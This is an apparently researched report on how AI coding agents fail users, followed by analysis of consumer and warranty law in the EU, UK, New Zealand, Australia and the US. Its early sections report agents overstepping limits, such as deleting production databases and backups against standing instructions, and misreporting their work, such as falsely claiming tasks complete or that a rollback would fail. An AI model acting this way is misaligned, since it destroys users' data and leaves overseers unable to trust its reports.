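In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. The logs date from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from developers who published them or agreed to share them. The researchers counted "misalignment" only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, searched the logs for such episodes. A second pass discarded nearly half of the episodes it found because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

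The episodes took seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can take several forms.

| Form | Share of episodes (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3 | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0 | Building endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6 | Declaring a feature complete that failed at the next use |
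| Writing faulty code | 17.8 | Adding a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6 | Blaming old cached files for errors in the current code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2 | Changing a slide's format when asked why it was in landscape |
| Running malformed commands | 2.9 | Using syntax that the user's shell did not accept |

In the case of the unfinished feature, a developer asked the agent to verify a task item by item, and it replied that 10 of 10 items were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. Like a bug tracker, the study includes only false reports that someone noticed. Unnoticed ones may do the most harm, because the developer ships the code.

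In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted to let customers log in without passwords, and the agent's changes destroyed the existing customer accounts. Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, so a programmer with five sessions each working day would have one roughly every year and a half. This estimate is rough, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

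Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of episodes. In a hypothetical example, every 1,000 messages lead to 150 episodes at the start, including 45 broken instructions, and to 80 at the end, including 36. The number of broken instructions falls, but their share rises from 30% to 45% because all other faults fall faster, from 105 to 44.

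The share of broken instructions seems to have grown, since the increase appears in both code editors and terminals when they are analysed separately. The growth in false reports is less certain. It is not statistically significant in either group alone, and it may partly reflect the larger number of terminal sessions in later months, because false reports are more common in those sessions. The shift towards terminals could also explain some of the overall decline in episodes per message, since terminal sessions had 0.05 episodes per message and editor sessions had 0.13. Tang and colleagues report the decline only for both groups together.

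They suggest that training may reward code that passes tests and answers that sound complete, while obedience to a developer's particular instructions is harder to measure. This is plausible, but they did not test it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* provides some experimental evidence on when agents break instructions. In its tests, three smaller models (GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) were more likely to violate a standing instruction when it conflicted with a value such as security or privacy, when there was pressure in their environment to break it, and as a session grew longer.

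### Three cases of lost data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an application with Replit, a service that writes and runs its customers' software. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told Replit's AI agent not to change anything. On the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware, he found that the agent had deleted his production database, which holds a running service's real data. The agent was working in the development environment but also had access to the production database.

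The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, its false report might have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most convincing measure because it works even when the model fails to follow an instruction.

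In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its production database in nine seconds. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor's agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was assigned a routine task in a test environment and had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them.

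When login credentials did not match, the agent found a token (a digital key) and used it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had not realized that the token allowed this. Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details, some of which come from the agent's explanation. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, as it generates any other text, so the explanation is weaker evidence than a log.

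PocketOS first had to rebuild what it could by hand. Railway's chief executive later helped restore the data, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Several Codex users lost data in July 2026, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, asked for a cleanup and lost almost every file on his Mac. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, asked for a small set of test data. The model produced it and ran some tests, then deleted data without being asked, including his whole production database. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier, but Shumer could not recover his files, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*.

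OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that such deletions most commonly occurred when users had granted full access without turning on either the sandbox or "auto review", an automatic check on risky actions. Willison (2026) quotes his explanation that the model tried to change HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the change to HOME lasted only for the command that made it and the next command deleted whatever folder HOME pointed to. The explanation fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, since a production database is not normally in a personal folder.

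OpenAI had seen similar behavior before the release. The model's system card (the safety document published with it) describes an incident in which a user asked it to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it picked numbers 5, 6 and 7 and deleted work there. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August OpenAI had fixed the fault that emptied home folders. According to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, the fix included new instructions to the model about system settings and stronger checks on risky deletions.

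It did not end all such complaints. In November, lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex with a newer model had wrecked a server it was supposed to restart, at a claimed cost of more than $10,000.

Other companies' tools have made mistakes like OpenAI's with the home folder. In August, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's profile folder for a temporary backup and erased it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. In September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows folder link connected the copy to the real project. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including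 a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the professor, William Baude, recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Google's Gemini CLI had deleted a user's files in 2025. These cases don't establish whose tool deletes data most often, because a loss is more likely to make the news when the person who suffers it is well known.

### AI-written code and human code

Mistakes in the code that an agent writes may take months to appear, whereas a missing database is obvious. Researchers disagree about whether agents' code contains more mistakes than human code.

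Some of the figures in this debate come from companies that sell code checking. Veracode, the source of the 52% vulnerability rate for Opus 4.7, sells security testing and stands to gain if customers distrust AI-written code. The figure could still be accurate, but it measures the model against a standard, so it doesn't show whether programmers would do better on the same tasks.

Studies without that commercial interest give mixed results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used automatic checkers to compare human code with code from three AI models. In Python, the human samples contained 429,247 defects, more than those of two models but fewer than the 574,916 of the third, Qwen. All three models often left function arguments unused, whereas more than half of the human defects concerned interfaces, the points where pieces of code connect. Such checkers flag many things that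 never affect a user, and unused arguments are usually harmless, so a higher count does not necessarily mean a less reliable program.

Following code after it enters a real project is more useful. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined files in which a person had fixed a bug and identified who had made the change before each fix. If AI had made 30% of all changes and its code were as buggy as anyone's, it should account for about 30% of the changes that came just before fixes. The actual share was 0.33 times the expected share for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider, another coding agent.

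This is the best evidence that AI-written code is not worse, but it probably understates how many bugs the agents introduce. It counts only bugs that people fixed, and developers increasingly have agents fix bugs too. People have also had less time to find bugs in recent code. The same study found that developers reversed OpenHands's changes 34% more often than human ones.

Developers also discard some of the agent's code before anyone counts its bugs. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 terminal sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version. Comparisons of finished projects therefore measure the combined work of the agent and the person who checked its code, and probably overstate the quality someone would get by accepting everything the agent writes.

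"AI-written code" may be too broad a category. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 proposed changes from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working on the same projects, and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. Ninety days is short for software that may run for ten years, and *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how AI-written code affects the long-term cost of maintaining a program.

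The evidence so far does not support a general claim that agents write worse code than people. But a seller can't fairly use that evidence to excuse a particular fault, since knowing that a human might have made the same mistake doesn't help a buyer whose program fails.

### Permissions, defaults and backups

Many people blame the user when an agent deletes something. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, every GPT-5.6 deletion reported by July had occurred in full-access mode, with neither Codex's sandbox nor its approval settings on. OpenAI's documentation from November 2025, as quoted by thomas34298 in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, described a default mode that let Codex edit files in the project folder but required approval to work elsewhere. In that mode, Codex should need the user's approval before emptying a home folder. Users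 who turned the protection off chose to do so, and they could also have kept backups. Many Reddit users took this view of the 48,000 deleted files, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

The argument is strong when someone gives an agent unrestricted access to a computer that holds the only copy of their work. It is weaker in the Claude Code case, because that user had prepared a test copy and told the agent to change nothing else, roughly as a cautious person would. Lemkin had imposed a freeze, but only Replit could have built the separation between databases needed to enforce it. Crane's company was careless with a powerful token, but it did not design the system that let one unconfirmed request erase both the data and the backups. Crane put more of the blame on these surrounding systems than on the model. He also noted that Railway had encouraged its customers to use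 coding agents, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

OpenAI did not use the users' choice of settings as an excuse. Sottiaux wrote that deletion was "of course not how we want the system to behave", even in full-access mode, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. This seems right, because a user who grants full access accepts that a mistake may do more damage, but has not asked for the deletion of a home folder. OpenAI could probably also have strengthened its checks on deletions before the release. It knew from its own testing that the model sometimes substituted one target for another, and it strengthened the checks within about five weeks of the complaints.

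Vendors also promote these tools as able to work with little supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to watch them closely. In the cases where Tang and colleagues' logs show that a problem was resolved, the developer had to object first in 91.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3.0%. Constant approval requests are tiresome and defeat much of the purpose of an agent, so some customers will predictably switch them off. A vendor that profits from unattended use should expect this and keep a few protections in every mode, such as a confirmation before the tool deletes a home folder or a live database.

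Whatever the law says about compensation, users can prevent or reverse many losses by withholding credentials for live data and keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. Baude recovered his notes because Dropbox held older versions that Claude could not reach, while PocketOS lost its database and its backups in the same nine seconds.

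## Quality rights that consumer law gives and sellers cannot remove

A subscriber whose AI coding tool flickers, freezes or gives worse answers than it did last month has a complaint about the product's quality. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia, the law sets a minimum quality for software that consumers pay for, and sellers cannot lower it through their contract terms. However, many programmers do not count as consumers.

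### Conformity in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers contracts for digital content and digital services, and member states have applied it through their own laws since January 2022. Digital services include those that let a consumer "create, process, store or access data in digital form", so an AI coding tool seems to qualify. The service must conform to both the contract and what a consumer may reasonably expect.

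The Directive calls the contractual part of this test subjective. The service must match the description, quantity, quality and functions that the parties agreed on. It must also suit any special purpose that the consumer mentioned beforehand and the seller accepted. In June 2026, Anthropic's faulty usage meter blocked some subscribers too early, so they arguably received less than the agreed quantity.

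The objective part applies even if the contract doesn't mention quality. The service must have the qualities, including functionality, continuity and security, that are normal for its type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Advertising and other public statements help determine what a consumer may expect, unless the seller shows, for example, that it had corrected the statement or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase.

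A seller can avoid an objective requirement only if it tells the consumer before the sale that a particular feature falls short and the consumer accepts this "expressly and separately". Anthropic's help-page sentence "We don't guarantee uninterrupted service" probably does not meet these conditions, because a customer can subscribe without seeing it. Occasional outages may still be lawful, but only because they are normal for online services. A contract term waiving the consumer's rights in advance is not binding.

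The seller must keep a subscription in conformity for as long as it runs, which includes supplying the necessary updates. If a fault appears during that time, the seller has to prove that the service was in conformity. The consumer must cooperate, within reason, in finding out whether their computer caused the problem.

The consumer's first remedy is usually a free repair, within a reasonable time of reporting the fault and without significant inconvenience. If the seller fails to provide this, or the fault returns or is very serious, the consumer may claim a price reduction or end the contract. A consumer cannot end a paid contract over a minor fault, but the seller must prove that the fault is minor.

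Consumers make these claims against the company that sold them the subscription. If another company's model fails inside Cursor, a European consumer can complain to Cursor, which may then have a claim against the model's maker under national law.

The Directive also regulates deliberate changes, such as a lower usage allowance. The contract must permit the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the seller must explain the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the seller must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right if the seller lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, but the seller must still tell them about that option in advance.

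### Satisfactory quality in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer made known, and as described. According to the government's explanatory notes, this covers cloud software because some content always reaches the consumer's device. The same standards apply to content the servers send later and to the software after each update.

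Quality is satisfactory if a reasonable person would think so, given the description, the price and other circumstances. The notes give the example that people would expect less from a 69p app than from a £5.99 one. By that reasoning, a $200 plan should be better than a $20 plan, although the more expensive plans mainly offer more usage of the same software.

Freedom from minor defects can be part of satisfactory quality, but according to the notes it is "the norm to encounter some bugs" in complex software on release. This helps the makers of coding tools, but the remark concerns new releases, so it is a weaker excuse for a bug that customers have been reporting for months.

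The consumer has to prove that the content is faulty. If a fault appears within six months of supply, the law normally presumes that it was there from the start. The consumer can then demand a repair or replacement. If that is impossible, or the seller takes too long or causes significant inconvenience, the consumer can demand a price reduction of up to the full price. Unlike in the EU, the consumer cannot end the contract because of poor quality. This matters more to someone who has paid for a year in advance than to a monthly subscriber, who can cancel.

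A seller cannot exclude these rights by contract, and being based abroad does not necessarily exempt it from them. According to Trading Standards' *Digital Content Guidance for Business* (2015), the rules could apply to any trader that markets digital content to consumers living in the UK.

### Goods or services in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand and Australia have no separate category for digital products. Software must therefore be treated as either goods or a service, and consumers generally have stronger rights when they buy goods than when they buy services.

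New Zealand's *Consumer Guarantees Amendment Act 2003* added "computer software" to the definition of goods. The current *Consumer Guarantees Act 1993* requires goods to be of acceptable quality, meaning as fit for their usual purposes, free from minor defects, safe and durable as a reasonable consumer who knew about any hidden defects would accept. The consumer can demand a repair and reject the goods if the seller doesn't provide one in a reasonable time. If the defect is substantial, the consumer can reject the goods immediately or keep them and claim compensation for their lost value. A company that tries to exclude these rights in a consumer contract commits an offence.

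But a supplier of goods under the Act must transfer ownership or possession of them. A Claude Code subscriber possesses the harness, which runs on their own computer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The subscription might therefore be at least partly a service.

For services, the main guarantee is that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill. Whether a subscription counts as a service or as goods could decide a case about the bug that deleted the model's reasoning in spring 2026. Anthropic could cite its reviews and tests as evidence of reasonable care, but that would not help if the subscription counts as goods, because the product itself would have to be acceptable.

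Australia has the same difficulty. In the Federal Court of Australia's *ACCC v Valve (No 3)* (2016), the national consumer regulator sued Valve, the American company behind the games shop Steam. Valve had tried to exclude refunds in its terms, even for faulty games, and argued that the law of Washington State applied, according to Dundas Lawyers. But the court held that software supplied online counts as goods under Australian law. Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) adds that data supplied with the software may not be goods if a computer does not execute it. A coding tool combines both, since its harness is a program but the model's answers are mostly text.

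Australian law classifies the transaction as a whole, so a consumer cannot claim for both faulty goods and a faulty service in the same purchase. The remedies depend on whether the failure is major or minor. A failure is major if, for example, the consumer would not have bought the product had they known about it, or if the product is unfit for its stated purpose and cannot be easily fixed within a reasonable time. If goods have a major failure, the consumer can choose a refund, a replacement or compensation for the lost value. If a service does, the consumer can cancel it or pay less for it. If the failure is minor, the seller chooses how to put it right.

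### What officials have said about AI

The Treasury report is the closest official guidance on AI subscriptions. It gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot malfunctions and misleads the business's customers, the business is liable to them. But the business may have a claim against the chatbot's supplier, because it bought the subscription as a consumer and the product was not fit for its purpose.

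The Australian Treasury concluded that the existing guarantees generally suit AI products, but conceded that they can be hard to apply because early buyers have little to compare a new technology with and the quality of an answer depends partly on the user's request. Some of the people consulted also doubted that supplying a service again would help if the fault lay in the algorithm. Treasury recommended clarifying the definition of goods instead of creating a new category for digital products.

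Consumer NZ, an independent consumer organization, is less confident. Pratley (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, considers a subscriber to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot whose AI stops performing as expected after a month. She points out that the law requires goods to be durable, but it isn't obvious what this means for a product that is supposed to change. She concludes that several such questions "don't have clear answers yet".

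*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), deals mainly with a different situation, in which businesses use agents for tasks such as answering customers or processing refunds. According to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), businesses are responsible for their AI agents just as they are for their human ones, though the guidance isn't legally binding. A coding tool's maker would be unwise to rely on the argument that the model, not the company, made the mistake.

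### Who counts as a consumer

These rights are of little use to someone whom the law does not regard as a consumer. The four systems define the term as follows:

- In the EU, a consumer is an individual acting for purposes "outside that person's trade, business, craft, or profession".
- In the UK, a consumer is an individual acting "wholly or mainly" outside their business or profession, as the law firm CMS explains. This includes some people who buy for both private and business reasons.
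- In New Zealand, a consumer is a person or company that acquires something "of a kind ordinarily acquired for personal, domestic, or household use". The buyer must not intend to resell it or consume it in a process of production.
- In Australia, the buyer can also be a company. Anyone who pays no more than a set amount is a consumer, whatever the product, and so is anyone who buys a product of a kind ordinarily acquired for private use. The limit was once $40,000, the figure still printed in Australian Competition Law's *Meaning of Consumer*, but is now $100,000. There is an exception for goods bought for resale or for use as materials in production.

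The table applies these definitions to three users of the same tool.

| User | EU | UK | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who pays personally | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Freelancer who also codes for fun | Uncertain, and no if the purchase was for work | Only if the purpose was mainly private | Probably, unless the contract validly excludes it | Almost certainly |
| Employee on a company account | No | No | Not the employee, but perhaps the company | Not the employee, but usually the company |

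The freelancer's position is the hardest to predict. The UK Act probably protects them if 70% of their use is for their own projects, but probably not if 70% is for clients. The EU definition has no such rule for mixed purposes. Someone who buys a tool for paid work and occasionally uses it to work on a game at the weekend will struggle to claim that the purchase was private.

In New Zealand the kind of product matters more than the buyer's purpose. A seller could argue that coding tools are mostly for professionals, but many plans also include a general chatbot, and Cursor's comes with Grok and X. The parties to a business sale can agree in writing to exclude the Act, but only if this is fair and reasonable. A court would consider whether the freelancer could negotiate or had to accept the seller's standard terms, as most people who pay $20 by card do.

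The exceptions for production do not seem to exclude a freelancer who uses up an allowance while producing software, since an allowance is not much like timber or flour. The Australian exception covers only goods, so it would not apply if the subscription were a service. Australian courts also presume that a buyer who claims to be a consumer is one unless the other side proves otherwise.

The EU and UK rules probably leave out most users of AI coding tools in Europe, because programming is a profession and vendors sell special plans to employers. Suppose that 100 people use a tool, 60 of them on company accounts, 25 as freelancers who work mainly for clients, and 15 as hobbyists. The EU and UK rules would clearly protect only the hobbyists, whereas the Australian guarantees could cover almost all of the purchases.

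### Persistent flicker

For protected consumers, it is hard to say whether flicker breaches these standards, because the EU test refers to what is normal for services of the same type. Several coding tools flickered in 2025, so Anthropic could argue that a steady screen was not yet normal. If courts accepted this argument, a fault shared by a whole industry would rarely be a breach.

Codex already kept most of its finished text still, which suggests that buyers could reasonably expect a steadier display. Anthropic had also promised a "buttery smooth UI" in October 2025, and public statements like that count towards the quality buyers can expect. An occasional flash is probably not a breach, but a display that repeatedly sends readers back to the top of the conversation probably is.

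A screen recording should be enough to show that the fault exists. In the EU, Anthropic would then have to prove that its service was in conformity, and it might blame the customer's terminal, since some terminals show less flicker than others. The customer would have to cooperate by naming the terminal or perhaps trying another. In the other three systems, the customer has to prove the fault.

The remedy would be a repair within a reasonable time, which in the EU starts when the customer reports the defect. More than eight months passed between McGugan's public description of the flicker and the release of fullscreen mode. That delay is hard to call reasonable, particularly because a rival, Amp, had replaced its flickering display by September 2025. Fullscreen mode may also fall short legally as a repair, because it disables the terminal's own search and a repair must not cause significant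 inconvenience. The consumer could then claim a price reduction, probably a small one because the tool still did its main job.

### Weekly freezes

A tool that freezes every week is easier to judge. The EU test lists continuity as a quality, and few people would call a weekly freeze satisfactory or acceptable in a product they use for hours at a time. If the fault lies in the tool or the vendor's servers, the freezing is probably a breach in all four systems.

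Proof is harder, because a freeze can also come from the user's network, laptop or own code. According to the Australian Treasury, a consumer seeking a remedy under the guarantees only has to show that a malfunction occurred, not diagnose its exact cause. That rule is sensible for software whose inner workings the customer cannot see. A record of each freeze, with the time, the version and whether typing still worked, would make the claim much stronger.

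Repeated faults can change the remedy. In Australia, two or more minor failures can together count as a major one if a reasonable consumer who knew about them all would not have bought the product. In the EU, a consumer whose tool freezes again after an attempted repair can ask for a price reduction or, unless the vendor proves that the fault is minor, end the contract. A British consumer can claim a price reduction if the vendor doesn't repair the fault in a reasonable time.

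### Five weeks of reduced quality

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for about five weeks in spring 2026, but it is doubtful that this breached quality rules. Those rules generally compare a product with a minimum standard, not with the same product a month earlier. A tool that drops from excellent to good may still be of satisfactory quality, and Anthropic's own tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks.

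The EU rule on deliberate changes is more useful here because it compares the service before and after the change. Anthropic let most users return to high effort, so those users probably had no right under this rule to leave free of charge. But if the loss was more than minor, the company still had to tell them in advance, and its dialog box may not have met that duty. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop app could not change the setting, so they have a better argument for a right to leave free of charge if the loss was more than minor.

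The bug that deleted old reasoning is more likely to be a breach, since it made the tool forgetful and probably drained customers' allowances. Customers would normally struggle to prove such a hidden fault, but they could use Anthropic's April 2026 report, which described it, as evidence. The EU rules put the burden of proof on the company anyway.

The remedy is less certain because Anthropic has since fixed the bug. A European consumer usually has to give the seller a chance to repair a fault before claiming money, and a prompt repair can end the matter. The subscriber could reply that the repair does not undo the earlier weeks of faulty service, or that it took too long. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Directive's wording does not clearly settle either.

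### A price reduction on a monthly subscription

Suppose that a seller accepts that its service was below standard for five weeks and failed to repair it in a reasonable time. The Directive requires a reduction in proportion to the lost value, for the period in which the service was not in conformity:

reduction = price for the faulty period × (value without the fault − value with the fault) ÷ value without the fault

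A subscriber on a $100 monthly plan pays about $116.67 for 35 days, counting a month as 30 days. If the fault made the tool worth 20% less, the reduction is 116.67 × 0.2, or $23.33. The next table shows the reduction for other plans and losses of value.

| Monthly price | 3% loss of value | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.70 | $4.67 | $11.67 |
| $100 | $3.50 | $23.33 | $58.33 |
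| $200 | $7.00 | $46.67 | $116.67 |

The price and the dates are easy to establish, but the loss of value is harder. Anthropic measured a 3% drop in one test of its length instruction, but a 3% lower score doesn't necessarily make a tool worth 3% less, because one extra failure can waste a programmer's afternoon. The deletion bug could have reduced the value much more for a few people. In the worst case calculated earlier, an allowance covered only about 13% of the usual work, a loss of 87%. Over the 15 days the bug lasted, that would justify a reduction of $43.50 on a $100 plan.

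A European consumer who is entitled to end the contract can get more. The seller must then return the full price for the period when the service did not conform, which is $116.67 in the example instead of $23.33, plus anything paid in advance for later months. Whether the fault is minor may therefore affect the refund more than the exact loss of value does.

Either way, these sums are small compared with the effort of claiming them. The Australian Treasury cites a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had acted on a recent problem had not yet had it resolved, and only 23% had resolved it directly with the business. New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal hears claims of up to NZ$60,000, but few people would file a claim for $4.67. The Directive also provides for public bodies or consumer organizations to take action, which makes more sense when thousands of subscribers have each lost a few dollars.

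None of these amounts covers lost files or working time. The Directive leaves compensation to national law, as ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* notes.

### The same faults in a washing machine

Washing machines and computer programs are both goods in New Zealand, according to Community Law's *Automatic guarantees when buying from a business*. Comparing them can help show whether people have become too tolerant of bad software. The laws do not set a number of days for repairs, so the times below are only estimates of what a customer might reasonably accept.

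| Washing machine | Coding tool | Likely seriousness | Reasonable time for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display flashes, but the clothes come out clean | Persistent flicker | Minor | Several weeks |
| It stops in the middle of a wash once a week | Weekly freezes | Minor at first, major if it continues | One or two weeks |
| It washes slightly worse after a technician changes a setting | Lower reasoning effort | Minor, if the customer can change the setting back | A few days |
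| It starts each wash again from the beginning | Repeated loss of the model's reasoning | Major if a repair takes too long | One or two weeks |

By this standard, the 15 days Anthropic took to fix the deletion bug were not too bad, but it took far too long to fix the flicker. The owner of a new washing machine shouldn't have to wait eight months for a working display, even if the machine still washes well.

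A customer's reason for buying a product can also affect whether a failure counts as substantial. Pratley describes a fridge whose AI function stops working while the fridge still keeps food cold. The supplier can normally choose between a refund, a repair and a replacement, but a customer who bought the fridge specifically for its AI could argue that the failure is substantial and reject the fridge. A programmer who chose a coding tool for its work on long projects could make a similar argument if the tool repeatedly failed to keep track of its earlier work.

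In some ways a software maker should be held to a shorter time limit, because it needs no spare parts or home visits and can send one fix to every customer on the same day. It can often also restore the previous version, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its December 2025 renderer.

Finding the cause can take longer, however, and a design fault may require months of work. A shop that sold a badly designed washing machine could offer the customer a different model in the meantime, but replacement is rarely a useful remedy for software because another copy of the same coding tool would have the same fault. If a repair will take months, the customer should get a price reduction early, while still putting up with the fault.

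## American warranty law and what vendors' terms disclaim

American law also treats a sale as including a promise of quality, but most states let the seller disclaim it in the contract. The makers of AI coding tools do so in their consumer terms. They can also argue that a subscription is not a sale of goods, so the promise never applied.

### Merchantability and its exclusion

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law, and every state except Louisiana has adopted some version of its Article 2, which governs sales of goods. Under section 2-314, a merchant who regularly sells goods of a certain kind implicitly promises that they are merchantable. Among other things, the goods must "pass without objection in the trade" under the contract's description and be fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods.

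Merchantable goods need not be excellent. A coding tool that flickers but edits code correctly would probably qualify, while one that freezes every week might not. The warranty also protects business buyers, so a freelancer would not have to prove that they are a consumer, whereas in Europe they would.

Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude this warranty. A written exclusion must be conspicuous and mention merchantability by name, or the seller can use a phrase such as "as is" that makes the exclusion plain. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use both methods and put the exclusion in capital letters "to make sure that you see it", which is also a common way to meet the conspicuousness rule. A few states, including Massachusetts and Maryland, do not let sellers of consumer goods exclude merchantability.

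Even if a warranty survives, section 2-719 lets the parties limit the buyer's remedies, for example to repair or a refund. But if the limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose", as when a seller promises only repairs and cannot make the product work, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. A court will also refuse to enforce an exclusion of consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost profits) if it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The Code presumes that such an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

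Anysphere, the SpaceXSI affiliate that makes Cursor, has tried to rule out the first exception by stating in its *Terms of Service* that the limits apply "even if any limited remedy fails of its essential purpose".

### When a seller gives a written warranty

The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal law of 1975, restricts disclaimers only by sellers who choose to give a written warranty. A seller who gives one on a consumer product costing more than $10 must label it "full" or "limited". If the product costs more than $15, the seller must also state the terms clearly and let buyers read them before the sale.

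A seller who gives a written warranty cannot disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability. A limited warranty can restrict only how long that implied warranty lasts. A full warranty requires the seller to repair defects free of charge within a reasonable time, and to offer a refund or replacement if repeated repairs fail. Consumers who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, which makes it more practical to sue over a small sum.

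The Act probably does not cover an AI subscription, for two reasons. First, it applies to "tangible personal property" that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, which describes a laptop much better than access to a model on a server. Second, the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor contain no written warranty. The Act thus gives sellers an odd incentive to offer none, because a company that guaranteed a product for 90 days would also have to honor the implied warranty, which it could otherwise disclaim.

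### Goods or a service

Article 2 defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. When a contract mixes goods and services, most courts ask which predominates. They consider the wording of the contract, the seller's business, and how much of the value lies in the goods.

In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software was goods, even though the contract also included services. The court compared a program to music, which becomes goods when it is recorded on a disc. In *Rottner v. AVG Technologies* (2013), a federal court in Massachusetts applied the same rule to a downloaded program.

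The Indiana Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Conwell v. Gray Loon* (2009), where a marketing firm had designed a client's website and hosted it on the firm's own server. The court treated this as a service and warned against classifying software as goods merely because it arrives on a physical medium.

A coding subscription partly resembles both sets of facts. The customer receives a copy of the harness, as Rottner received a copy of his program, but not of the model. Because subscribers pay for an allowance of model use, the service probably predominates. The contracts support this view, since a sale transfers ownership and Anthropic grants only "rights of access and use". That wording is not decisive, because the vendors wrote it and courts have often applied Article 2 to software licenses that transfer no ownership.

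Some courts instead look at the part that caused the problem. In *Anthony Pools v. Sheehan* (1983), a man fell from the diving board of his new swimming pool. Maryland's highest court applied the warranty of merchantability to the board, although building the pool was mainly a service. By that reasoning, a program that runs on the customer's computer and draws a flickering display could be defective goods, while an outage would be a failure of service. A 2022 amendment to the Code, which many states have adopted, similarly applies the rules about goods to the goods in a contract even when the contract is mainly for services.

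Winning this argument may not help the customer much. The law usually implies only a duty of reasonable care if the subscription is a service, and the seller's disclaimer will usually exclude the implied warranty of merchantability if it is goods. The distinction matters most in states like Maryland that forbid such disclaimers for consumer goods, but even there the vendor will invoke a contract clause under which another state's law applies.

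### What the vendors' terms contain

The table covers the American consumer terms, including those in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is" and "as available" | "As is" | "As is" and "as available", with no promise to correct errors |
| Actions of the agent | User responsible for all of them | User responsible for those of "dots and related agentic features" | User bears all the risk of code that runs without confirmation |
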